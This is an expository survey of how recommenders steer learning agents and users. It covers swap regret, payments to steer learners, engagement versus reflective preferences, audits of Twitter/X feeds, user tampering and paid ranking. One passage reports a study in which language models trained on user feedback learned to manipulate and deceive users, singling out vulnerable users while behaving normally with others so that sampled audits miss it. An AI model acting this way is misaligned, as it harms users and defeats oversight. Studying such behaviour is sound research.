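When the signals are route names, Carissimo and colleagues can check whether drivers have learned to follow them. They call a recommendation *aligned* if the learner, on hearing it, already rates the recommended route highest. *Recommendation alignment* is the share of recommendations that are aligned, and they suggest it as a measure of trust. They call a misaligned recommendation *manipulative* if the recommender gives it knowing that it is misaligned.

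They find a trade-off between alignment and welfare. The heuristic that ignored alignment gave the shortest travel times, but many of its recommendations were misaligned. A second version, which gave aligned recommendations whenever it could, had the best alignment but longer travel times. The trade-off disappeared when the learners began with tables that led them to disobey every recommendation and explored more than 8 percent of the time. In that case, the second version had both better alignment and the shortest travel times.

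Alignment compares a recommendation with what the learner believes, not with what is good for the learner. In the two-route network, the recommender told everyone to go "up" on the first day, and from then on every learner did the opposite of what it was told, so alignment was zero. If the recommender instead tells everyone to go "down" on the first day, the learners still all go up, but this worsens their entry for going up when told "down". They then follow every later recommendation, and alignment is 100 percent. Travel times are the same in both cases.

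Alignment can also be high when the outcome is the worst possible. If all the drivers in the Braess network have learned to cross when they hear "cross", a recommender that always says "cross" has perfect alignment, and every trip has a travel time of 2.

The definition of manipulation has a similar problem. Suppose a driver hears "up" and goes up because an outdated entry makes crossing look slow. The recommendation is aligned, so it doesn't count as manipulative, even though the recommender deliberately caused the false belief. But if a driver wrongly believes that a fast route is slow, a recommender that truthfully suggests the fast route counts as manipulative.

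Alignment is a useful measure when the learner's estimates are accurate, because an aligned recommendation is then also an obedient one. If the recommender keeps to a fixed rule, other drivers' behaviour is stable, and the learner tries every action often enough, each entry approaches the true average payoff of that action after that recommendation. Steering in the Braess network depends on keeping the estimates from becoming accurate, because no obedient rule there can do much better than having everyone cross.

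### Swap regret

*Swap regret* is a better test because it uses the payoffs the agent could actually have had. It is the amount the agent could have gained by replacing each action with a fixed alternative every time it took that action. For example, a driver might ask, "What if I had crossed every time I went up?" Ordinary regret allows only one replacement for all past actions, such as "What if I had always crossed?" If the agent hears recommendations, both measures can also let the replacement depend on the recommendation.

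An agent has low swap regret if, for every action m it took and every alternative a′,

Σ [u(a′) − u(m)] ≤ a small amount,

where the sum runs over all the rounds in which it chose m. If we divide by the total number of rounds, this is the obedience inequality again, except that observed frequencies replace the probabilities in the recommender's rule. A *no-swap-regret* learner is one whose average swap regret per round shrinks towards zero.

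If all the players in a game learn in this way, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, even without a recommender. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) cite this link between regret and equilibrium as a reason to study players who learn instead of players who calculate an equilibrium.

Like obedience, low swap regret doesn't guarantee a good result. If the outcomes at the narrow bridge occur with the same frequencies as under the worst obedient rule, neither driver has any swap regret, but each averages only 3.6.

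### Which learners a persuader can exploit

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study a sender who faces a learning receiver over many rounds. In each round, the receiver first decides how to respond to each signal, based on past results, and the sender then chooses its rule for that round, without having committed to one in advance. Lin and Chen compare the sender's average payoff with the *one-shot optimum*, the most it could get by committing to a rule against a receiver who knows that rule and responds perfectly. In the purchase example, this optimum is the 0.6 the shop earns under the 3/7 rule.

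A sender can always get close to this optimum by using a fixed rule that leaves the receiver a small margin, provided the receiver's ordinary regret is low after each signal. If the shopper's average regret is at most 0.01 per round, a shop that recommends every good product and about 32 percent of the bad ones is sure to sell about 45 percent of the time. As the shopper's regret shrinks, the shop can raise the share of bad products it recommends towards 3/7, and its sales approach 60 percent.

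This is much better for the shop than cheap talk, where it sold nothing because shoppers expected it to lie. A shopper who learns from results keeps buying after that recommendation as long as doing so has turned out well in the past.

The sender can't do much better than the one-shot optimum if the receiver has low swap regret. If the shopper's average swap regret is at most 0.01, the shop can sell at most 61 percent of the time, even if it knows the learning algorithm and changes its rule every day. In the proof, Lin and Chen treat the shop's signal and the action the algorithm selects as one combined message. Low swap regret means the shopper could gain little by departing from this message, so the whole history is almost equivalent to a single rule that the shopper would willingly follow. No such rule can earn the shop more than the one-shot optimum.

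Low ordinary regret doesn't give the same protection. Lin and Chen prove this for *mean-based* learners, a class that includes several standard no-regret algorithms. When these learners receive a signal, they almost never choose an action whose total payoff in past rounds with that signal is well below another action's.

Their example can be retold with an investment adviser. Each day, either stock A or stock B rises, with equal probability, and the client can buy A, buy B or stay out. Buying A gains 0.1 if A rises, buying B gains 1 if B rises, and buying the wrong stock loses 1. The adviser earns 2 if the client stays out when B rises, loses 2 if the client stays out when A rises, and gets nothing if the client buys. If the adviser follows a fixed rule that the client understands, the adviser can't average more than 0, because the client stays out only when, given the advice, A is at least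 as likely to rise as B.

Suppose the adviser and client interact for 4,000 days, with equal numbers of A and B days in each half. For the first 2,000 days, the adviser is honest, showing green on A days and blue on B days. For each signal, the client keeps a running total of what each option would have earned.

| Option | Total after green, day 2,000 | Total after blue, day 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
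| Buy A | +100 | −1,000 |
| Buy B | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

The adviser then swaps the signals, so green now means that B will rise. The client buys A on green for another 100 days, until the total for A falls to 0. The total for buying B on green is still −900 and won't reach 0 until the last day, so the client stays out for the remaining 900 green days. The adviser earns 1,800. On blue, the client keeps buying B and loses 1 each time, because the gains built up in the first half last until the end.

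The adviser averages 0.45 a day, compared with 0 at the one-shot optimum. The client gains 1,100 in the first half and loses 1,100 in the second. Honest advice throughout would have earned the client 2,200.

The client has no ordinary regret, because no fixed response to green or to blue would have earned more than 0. But on the 900 green days when the client stayed out, buying B would have earned 900, so the client has swap regret of 900. A learner that tracked swap regret would notice that staying out on green was a mistake and start buying B.

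The payoff table in the November 2024 version of Lin and Chen's paper wrongly gives the sender −2 for the equivalent of buying B on an A day, which would cancel the sender's gain. Their calculation uses 0, as the adviser example does, and with that value the result holds.

Low ordinary regret still ensures that the client does almost as well as any fixed action would have. With a single agent and a stable environment, that means almost as well as the uninformed benchmark, which is 0 here. Low swap regret also prevents the adviser from earning more than a committed persuader could, but Lin and Chen note that this limit can fail when the receiver has private information.

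Both protections take longer to work when there are more signals. A receiver can achieve low regret by running a separate learning algorithm for each signal, but the guaranteed upper bound on total regret then grows with the square root of the number of signals, so it is about 5.6 times higher with 93 signals than with 3. A recommender that keeps inventing new signals can therefore keep its audience inexperienced for longer.

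### Whether signals alone can steer a no-regret learner

Carissimo and colleagues chose Q-learners partly because they suspected that recommendations could not steer no-regret learners. This isn't always true, because the adviser uses only signals to steer a client who has no ordinary regret. But the adviser knows which stock will rise and the client doesn't, whereas the route recommender has no such information about the roads.

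The conjecture is correct in the Braess network when there are many drivers. A driver who takes the upper route instead of crossing loses time equal to the share of drivers on that route, and the same is true of the lower route. If x and y are the shares on the upper and lower routes, the average driver loses x² + y² per round compared with crossing. For drivers without regret, the long-run average of this loss must shrink to zero, so almost everyone must end up crossing. The formula for the loss doesn't depend on the signals, so the result holds however the recommender varies them.

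When the Q-learners are steered to the optimum, x and y are both one half, and each driver has an average regret of 0.5 per round. The drivers do better as a group only because none of them learns that crossing would be faster. A driver who ignored the signals and kept exploring would soon find the faster route, but if all of them did this, they would lose the benefit of the steering.

### Steering with payments

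A recommender can steer no-regret learners if it can pay them. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study a mediator who watches a repeated game and pays players for particular actions. Because unlimited payments could produce any behaviour, the researchers ask how small a budget would be enough.

In one game, two players each choose to hunt or gather. Hunting together pays each player 5, and gathering together pays each 2. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. Both hunting and both gathering are Nash equilibria, and learners can settle on the worse one. The mediator can promise 2.1 to anyone who hunts while the other gathers. Hunting is then the better choice whatever the other player does, so no-regret learners end up hunting. Once both hunt, the mediator no longer has to pay.

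Zhang and colleagues extend this idea to other games by combining a small bonus for the desired action with compensation for the mistakes of others. They prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every no-regret learner, because the players can stay at a bad equilibrium until the money runs out. The total must grow with the number of rounds, but it can grow more slowly, so that the average payment per round shrinks to zero. In games where everyone moves once and at the same time, the average payment needed for standard learners shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so the mediator needs 16 times as many rounds to halve it.

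In games with several stages, the mediator may see only the moves players made, not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. A fixed cap on each payment can then make steering impossible. Steering works again if the cap can rise over time, but the average payment falls only in inverse proportion to the eighth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

A mediator that can pay players may still need to give them recommendations. Zhang and colleagues construct a game in which the mediator's preferred equilibrium requires players to randomise, and vanishing payments alone can't lead them to it. If the mediator can also give private advice, it can steer players to any Bayes correlated equilibrium.

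The target must be an equilibrium, however, because players need a reason to stay there once the payments have become small. The even split in the Braess network isn't an equilibrium, because a driver can gain 0.5 by crossing. The mediator would have to keep paying each no-regret driver about 0.5 in every round. Signals moved the Q-learners to this outcome without any payment, but only because Q-learners can keep making the same mistake.

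Yorulmaz and Başar combine payments, recommendations and signals for a mediator who doesn't know the players' payoffs. As with the Q-learners, each player keeps separate estimates for each signal, but here they must also have low regret after each signal. The mediator uses payments to find out what the players want, then steers them to its preferred equilibrium. Its average payment again shrinks with the eighth root of the number of rounds.

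Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents Under Model Uncertainty*, doubt that real agents have low regret, because low regret usually requires careful use of the whole history, whereas people give too much weight to recent events. The agents in their model update their behaviour using only their current behaviour and the current rewards. In the hunting game, the mediator had 500 steps to get both agents to hunt, without knowing whether they learned slowly or quickly. Success meant ending within 0.01 of the target.

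| Mediator's strategy | Success with slow learners | Total payments | Success with fast learners | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Infers the speed during the run | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A wrong guess about how agents learn can therefore make steering fail or waste money, but the mediator can correct much of the error by watching how the agents respond. In another test, agents with neural networks played a version of the game on a grid. The mediator saw only their recent moves and still steered them to the better outcome. This suggests that a mediator doesn't always need to see a learner's internal estimates to steer it, although the mediator here used payments instead of signals.

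Huang and colleagues limit each reward and weigh the total cost against how close the agents end up to the target, but they leave a fixed total budget for later work. They judge only the agents' final behaviour, so the target doesn't have to be an equilibrium, but the agents may drift away from it once the payments stop.

### Language-model agents

*Who Is Really Playing?* (2026), a study of language models in games, bears on steering only indirectly. The models are the recommenders, and each chooses instructions for its clients, who make up a share of the population. In one case, a model that guides 90 percent of the clients in each role tells them all to cooperate, while a model that guides the other 10 percent tells its clients to defect. The second model's clients earn more on average. In coordination games, clients of the model with the larger share do better because they are usually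 in the majority.

Other work studies language models as the agents. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) finds that they tend to cooperate in a network-sharing game and in a market game where firms choose how much to produce, and that fairness is central to their stated reasoning. The results depend on the model, the prompt and the context. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) tests whether reasoning models move towards Nash equilibrium in five repeated games. If agents did so in the Braess network, they would all cross, and a recommender could not improve their travel times with signals alone.

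None of these three papers tests whether an outside recommender can steer language-model agents by varying its signals. The results for Q-learners may not carry over to language models, because a Q-learner uses a colour only to look up the row its program keeps for that colour. A language model receives a recommendation as part of its context, which may also include past travel times or a description of who sent the recommendation. A direct test would need to vary what the agent knows about the recommender as well as which signals it receives.

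## Engagement, inconsistent preferences and preferences that recommendations change

A Q-learner picks the action with the highest estimated value, even if its estimates are out of date, but people don't always choose the action they think is best. Someone who meant to watch two videos can follow every recommendation, watch twelve, and wish afterwards that they had stopped at two. The obedience condition doesn't capture this problem, because it assumes that agents do what they judge best for themselves.

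Suppose a platform can show a user one of two feeds. The first keeps the user on the platform for 10 minutes and is worth 8 to them on reflection. The second keeps them there for 30 minutes and is worth 3. A recommender that maximises *engagement*, measured here by time spent, picks the second. The user then follows more recommendations but gets less value from them.

### Impulsive and reflective choice

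Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one reacts only to the item on the screen, while the reflective one looks ahead. They treat the reflective one's preferences as the user's real preferences. A visit to the platform works like this:

1. Before opening the app, the reflective self estimates what the whole visit will be worth, including any time lost to impulse. The user opens the app only if the estimate is positive.
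2. Each item is worth v on average while the user is still interested. It also takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere.
3. After each item, the user stays interested with probability q. Otherwise the user has had enough, and any further items are worth nothing.
4. Each item appeals to impulse with probability p, and the user then moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides, and leaves if the user has had enough.

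A visit therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts p/(1 − p) items. This gives

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

average worth = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, by analogy with potato chips. The model reproduces the two feeds above when every item lasts a minute, v = 2 and W = 1. The user then gains 1 from each wanted minute and loses 1 from each unwanted minute.

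| Feed | Wanted minutes | Unwanted minutes | Total minutes | Worth on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Second | 16.5 | 13.5 | 30 | 3 |
| Third | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The third feed is an addition to show that a platform that sees only total minutes can't tell it from the second.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform in this model aims to make its users happy and treats time spent as evidence of happiness. Replacing a greedy company with a charity would therefore not solve the problem if the charity used the same data.

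Suppose the platform starts with content that gives users 9 wanted minutes and never appeals to impulse, and then makes the content increasingly moreish. At p = 0.8, the average visit lasts 13 minutes and is worth 5. At p = 0.9, it lasts 18 minutes and is worth 0. If p rises any further, the reflective self no longer opens the app. The platform sees engagement double and then suddenly drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to users quitting "cold turkey", often after being among the most active.

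Engagement is highest at p = 0.9, where the user gets exactly the uninformed benchmark, like the shopper under the 3/7 rule. But users are guaranteed at least this benchmark only if they correctly predict their own impulses. At p = 0.95, a user loses 10 on average per visit, but one who believes that p is 0.8 expects to gain 5 and so opens the app.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports evidence of both impulse and misprediction from a randomised experiment on smartphone use. Participants who could limit their future screen time used their phones substantially less, which suggests that they had been using them more than they wanted to. Participants also seemed partly unaware of their self-control problems. *Digital Addiction* estimates that such problems cause 31 percent of social media use, though this figure depends on the paper's economic model as well as on the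 experiment.

### When engagement is a good guide

Moreish content can still be good for the user. Suppose content with more appeal to impulse is also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p, and the wanted part of a visit still lasts 9 minutes. As p rises from 0 to 2/3, the worth of a visit to the user rises from 9 to 13. Beyond that, the unwanted minutes grow faster than the enjoyment, and the worth falls, reaching 0 when p is about 0.95. The average visit lasts 11 minutes at the user's best point and 26.5 minutes at the platform's. Engagement is therefore a good signal of a visit's worth to the user only until p reaches 2/3.

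Engagement can also mislead when impulse plays no part. Suppose one repair tutorial holds viewers for 5 minutes at v = 3, and another covers the same repair in 12 minutes at v = 1.5. The first is worth 10 to the viewer and the second 6, but a recommender that maximises engagement picks the second. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best content only if it is more moreish or if it holds the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item.

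Some kinds of engagement are a sign that the recommender has failed. In Carvalho's simulation, people in a network either cooperate with their neighbours or cheat them, and they look for a new neighbour only when the current one cheats. The simulation measures engagement by the number of neighbours replaced. A recommender that always suggests cheaters scores highest, and one that always suggests cooperators scores lowest, because satisfied people stop asking for recommendations.

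Maximising engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. To check whether its content meets these conditions, a platform needs information other than viewing time. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were after each session. If impulse tends to outlast interest (p above q), satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer. The platform could also ask how long users had wanted to stay and subtract that from how long they stayed. It shouldn't aim only to minimise this difference, because the difference would also be zero if nobody used the app.

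The right design also depends on the content. Suppose the platform replaces one item in ten with a one-minute break, which is worth nothing, doesn't appeal to impulse and doesn't change the user's interest. In the second feed, the breaks shorten the average visit from 30 to 23.5 minutes and raise its worth from 3 to 9.5. In the first feed, which was barely moreish, they lower the average visit's worth from 8 to 7.2.

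### What audits of a real feed find

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares what Twitter's ranking showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-based feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, with no label showing which feed each came from.

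The table shows the engagement feed's effect relative to the chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings vary.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Whether the reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
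| Whether the reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so users spent more time with a ranking whose political tweets they liked less. But they slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, and reading them made people happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. The audit therefore doesn't support the broader claim that engagement ranking shows people things they don't want.

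Milli and colleagues also ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by how much the user wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A recommender that gives people what they ask for may therefore leave them with a more one-sided feed. With only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, the test couldn't show whether users would have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents.

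In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) audited the same platform after it became X, comparing the feed with people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. They asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, then used a language model to identify which of these values each post expressed.

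Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 would mean the same ordering of values and −1 the reverse. But the correlation between people's values and those the ranking promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats but a slightly positive one for Republicans, so the mismatch may not affect everyone.

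Replies may explain part of it. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, while the posts they replied to matched less well and, for Democrats, were slightly opposed to their values. People often reply because they disagree. In code Twitter published in 2023, the ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user replies to posts they disagree with, Twitter may therefore show them more posts of that kind.

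This differs from the potato-chip problem because the user may be glad to have replied and still not want ten more posts like that one. However, Epstein and colleagues recorded only 961 labelled engagements from 149 people, few of them replies, and didn't test whether replies cause the mismatch.

### Experiments that re-rank feeds

Researchers can audit a feed to see what it contains, but to find out how it affects people, they have to change it for some users chosen at random. Browser extensions now let them do this without the platform's cooperation.

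In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X before the 2024 American election. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

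Users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The first group also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but emotions did not differ significantly in the survey afterwards. The changes had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though the experiment may have been too small to detect modest effects on engagement.

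In a later, larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for up to six months. Some rankings promoted posts that might appeal to both parties, one also demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable sources.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced the index of political hostility by 0.03 SD and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a less hostile feed doesn't always reduce engagement.

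Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or attitudes to political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The extension changed only desktop feeds, so participants who also used their phones still saw the normal ranking there, which may have weakened the effects.

Stray and colleagues describe earlier experiments with Meta that found no effect on polarisation. These experiments gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. Gauthier and co-authors also found no change in hostility between parties when they switched X users between algorithmic and chronological feeds. These changes may have been too blunt. A chronological feed removes the platform's ranking but can still be full of hostile posts, whereas Piccardi and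 colleagues targeted those posts directly.

These results are better evidence about a feed's effect on society than about whether it serves its user. Hostility between parties matters for the group's welfare, but someone may sincerely enjoy reading attacks on their opponents. In the larger experiment, hostility fell slightly while users' own experiences got slightly worse, which suggests that the two goals can conflict. All of these experiments change the feed for only a few people. If everyone's ranking changed, writers would have different reasons to post, and the effects could be larger.

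### Recommenders that gain by changing users

So far the user's preferences, however inconsistent, have stayed fixed. If recommendations can change what a user likes, a recommender can also raise engagement by making the user easier to please.

Suppose a left-leaning reader clicks on 40 percent of the left-wing articles they see and 10 percent of the right-wing ones, but seeing ten right-wing articles would annoy them so much that they would click on 75 percent of left-wing articles from then on. A short-sighted recommender, which maximises only the chance of the next click, always shows left-wing articles and gets 12 clicks on average over 30 recommendations. A recommender that maximises total clicks can show ten right-wing articles first, which bring 1 click on average, and then 20 left-wing ones, which bring 15, for a total of 16. This plan gets more clicks on average than showing only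 left-wing articles if the recommender maximises clicks over at least 19 recommendations.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes this incentive as a causal path. A recommendation changes the user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks are the recommender's reward. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system to maximise reward over many steps, so the system can learn any plan that uses this path. A system trained to maximise only immediate reward can also change its users, but its training doesn't reward it for the later clicks that result.

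A company may reintroduce the incentive by accident. If it tests many short-sighted recommenders for several months and keeps the one with the most engagement, it may select one that happens to make users more extreme.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call the phenomenon *user tampering* and distinguish whether it is learnable from whether a recommender exploits it. Tampering is learnable if changing the user would increase the recommender's reward. A recommender exploits it if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Tampering can be learnable without being exploited, because training may never find a policy that tampers.

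To see whether it would, they trained a Q-learner to recommend 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users ranged from strong left to strong right. Whenever the recommender showed a user an article from the opposing side, the user's probability of clicking on articles from their own side rose, to a maximum of 75 percent.

With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to learn what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and devoted the second half to left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists didn't become more extreme in this simulation, and the recommender showed them centrist articles. It used the same strategy with users it wasn't trained on.

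Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation shows that a standard learning method can find such a plan, but they built the effect on users into the simulation. The plan also brought the recommender little benefit, since a simple alternative, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source, got about as many clicks. Piccardi and colleagues note that field experiments exposing real people to the other side have found both decreases and increases in polarisation.

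One remedy is to estimate the user's preferences at the start and reward the recommender for what that original user would have clicked on. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user. But as Kasirzadeh and Evans point out, people's preferences also change for reasons other than the recommender. If a reader becomes interested in politics after moving to a new city, this recommender will keep treating them as someone who isn't.

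Micah Carroll and co-authors (2022) proposed a more flexible method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under different recommenders. The designer then defines which changes are "safe", for example those that would happen without interference from the system, and training penalises the recommender for moving preferences outside this safe range. In their simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulation and still produced engagement. In real use, the penalty would depend on how accurately the model predicts changes in people's preferences, which nobody can check directly for a single user.

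Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several models, each representing a different interested party, and letting every model plan ahead except the one that represents the user's engagement. This removes the incentive they studied, but a model that plans ahead for certain creators might still have an incentive to change users' tastes in those creators' favour.

Later work found similar behaviour in language models, which can write whatever message gets the best response instead of choosing from existing articles. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., ICLR 2025) trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this brought better feedback. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned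 to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else, so an audit that samples ordinary conversations could easily miss the manipulation. Additional safety training and filtering by another model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

### Whose preferences should count

Before a designer can penalise harmful changes in preferences, someone has to decide which changes are harmful. Suppose a feed gradually introduces a viewer to talent shows. The numbers below show how much the viewer values an evening of each kind of programme under three sets of preferences.

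| Preferences | Documentaries | Talent shows | Effect of switching to talent shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the feed | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| After a year with the feed | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| After a year without the feed | 5 | 4 | −1 |

By the earlier self's standards, the feed has left the viewer worse off by 4 per evening. This standard protects against tampering because it gives the recommender no credit for tastes it creates. But it can also count good changes as harm. Someone who learns to enjoy opera, or who gives up a prejudice, ends up with a life that their earlier self might have rated poorly. The earlier preferences may not really be the person's own either. Milli and colleagues note that ranking influences which accounts people follow, so after a few years even a chronological feed partly reflects the algorithm.

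The later self is content, and arguably nobody else has the authority to tell this viewer that they are worse off. But if the later self's judgment is decisive, any sufficiently thorough change counts as an improvement. The reader who now clicks on 75 percent of left-wing articles after a campaign of deliberate annoyance would count as a success, because the new feed suits their new tastes better than the old feed suited their old ones. A recommender judged by this standard has an incentive to create tastes that are easy to satisfy.

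The third standard uses the preferences that the viewer would have had without the system. It allows for natural change, which is why Carroll and co-authors offer it as one possible definition of a safe shift. But nobody can observe these preferences. A randomised experiment can estimate how a feed changes people on average, but not what one particular viewer would have been like without it. "Without the system" is also ambiguous, since the viewer might have read books instead or used a rival app with a worse feed. And natural change isn't always good. If the viewer would otherwise have joined a cult, a feed that prevented this would count as interference under this standard.

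Kleinberg and colleagues favor the reflective self over the impulsive one when the two disagree on the same evening. This doesn't determine whether to use the preferences the viewer in the table had before the change or after it, because the viewer may have reflected carefully both times.

The fact that a viewer follows every recommendation doesn't show that the recommendations serve the viewer's interests. If the viewer's tastes change along the way, each recommendation can be the best available choice by the tastes of that moment, even though the viewer would have rejected the whole sequence at the start.

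Where the three standards agree, the choice between them doesn't matter. A feed that leaves someone unable to sleep has harmed them if they would dislike this under all three sets of preferences. When the standards disagree, as they do for talent shows, whoever defines the penalty is making a moral judgement about the user's life. It would help to know whether the viewer would still accept the change in their tastes if they were told how the feed had produced it. The annoyed reader might not, though a thorough enough change could also affect their answer.

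### Users who try to retrain the algorithm

Users who know that a recommender learns from their clicks can steer it themselves, for example by skipping a tempting video to avoid getting more like it. Shirali (2025) studies when this works in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. He models it as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. Here the users commit first and the algorithm responds by maximising engagement.

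In his model, the user's reflective self decides whether to accept a recommendation, but impulse determines how long the user then stays. The algorithm starts without information about each user's type and learns from what the user accepts or refuses during a session.

Suppose the algorithm can offer either of the two feeds from the beginning of this section each time it makes a recommendation. Some users get 8 from the 10-minute feed and 3 from the 30-minute one, while others really prefer the longer feed. If users of the first kind accept everything, the algorithm has no reason to offer them the shorter feed. To make the longer feed less profitable than the shorter one, they have to accept it less than a third of the time, because it keeps them three times as long.

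If enough users are of the first kind and are prepared to refuse, the algorithm offers the shorter feed from the start, and refusing costs them nothing. Otherwise it opens with the longer feed, and each user has to reveal their preference by refusing it. A refusal gives up 3 now in order to get 8 instead of 3 from then on. How attractive this is depends on how far ahead the user looks. Shirali measures this by an effective horizon, roughly the number of recommendations that the user takes into account. Refusing is worthwhile if

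horizon > (worth of better feed) / (worth of better feed − worth of tempting feed).

If the tempting feed is worth 3 and the other feed 8, the user's horizon has to exceed only 1.6 recommendations. If the tempting feed is worth 7, the horizon has to exceed 8 recommendations. Users with a shorter horizon accept the tempting feed every time, and the algorithm keeps offering it. Shirali describes this as the algorithm aligning the user to its own objective, even though the user moves first.

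The horizon is longest when the two feeds are almost equally good, but then the user loses little per recommendation by giving in, though the loss can add up over many sessions. Because the same user may want something different next time, the algorithm has to infer their preference again in each session, and the user may have to refuse again.

A button that signals disinterest would reduce this burden, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose pressing it lowers the user's payoff by 0.5 and the tempting feed is worth 7. Only users who want the other feed have a reason to press the button, so a single press is enough for the algorithm to identify them. They can then accept the tempting feed just under a third of the time, instead of having to refuse it every time, and the required horizon falls from 8 to about 6.2. The button helps less if it is harder to use, and past a certain point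 users do better without it.

Shirali assumes that users know what each feed is worth to them and that the algorithm knows the strategy of every type of user. Real users have to guess what their clicks teach the recommender. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often struggled to bring recommendations into line with their stated preferences, even when the platform gave them controls for doing so. Signals can also backfire. If someone on X replies to a hostile post to say that they never want to see such things again, an engagement ranking counts the reply as strong interest in the post.

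## Paid placement, ranking and AI assistants that recommend

A recommender can steer people just by choosing what they see first, without changing their tastes or beliefs. Suppose a shopper wants one of two items, worth 6 and 7 to the shopper. The shop always displays the item worth 6 first because it earns a commission on that item. Looking at the other item takes time and effort that the shopper values at 2. The shopper knows all this but still takes the first item, because the other is worth only 1 more.

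If the shop ordered the items at random, the shopper would take whichever came first and get 6.5 on average. A recommender that shared the shopper's objective would display the better item, worth 7. The paid ranking leaves the shopper 0.5 worse off than random order, even though the shopper chose rationally and nobody lied. The lower bound on the agent's payoff doesn't hold here, because the recommender has arranged the items so that reaching the better one reduces the shopper's payoff by 2.

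### How much an order can hide

However much the two items differ in value, a shopper who understands the ranking loses at most 2, the cost of looking at the second item, compared with seeing the best item first, and at most 1 compared with random order. If the second item were worth 16, this shopper would look at it and end up with 14. A shopper who wrongly believes that the shop puts the best item first would not look at it, and would lose 10.

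The shop may also be able to raise the cost of looking, for example by moving the second item to a later page. If looking costs the shopper 4, the shop can hide an item worth up to 10.

But wasting people's time drives some of them away. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2011) analyses this trade-off for an intermediary that helps consumers find stores. Suppose a shopping portal earns 1 for every store visit. Shoppers value reaching their favourite store at 10, and each visit costs them 2. Each shopper's alternative to using the portal is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 10.

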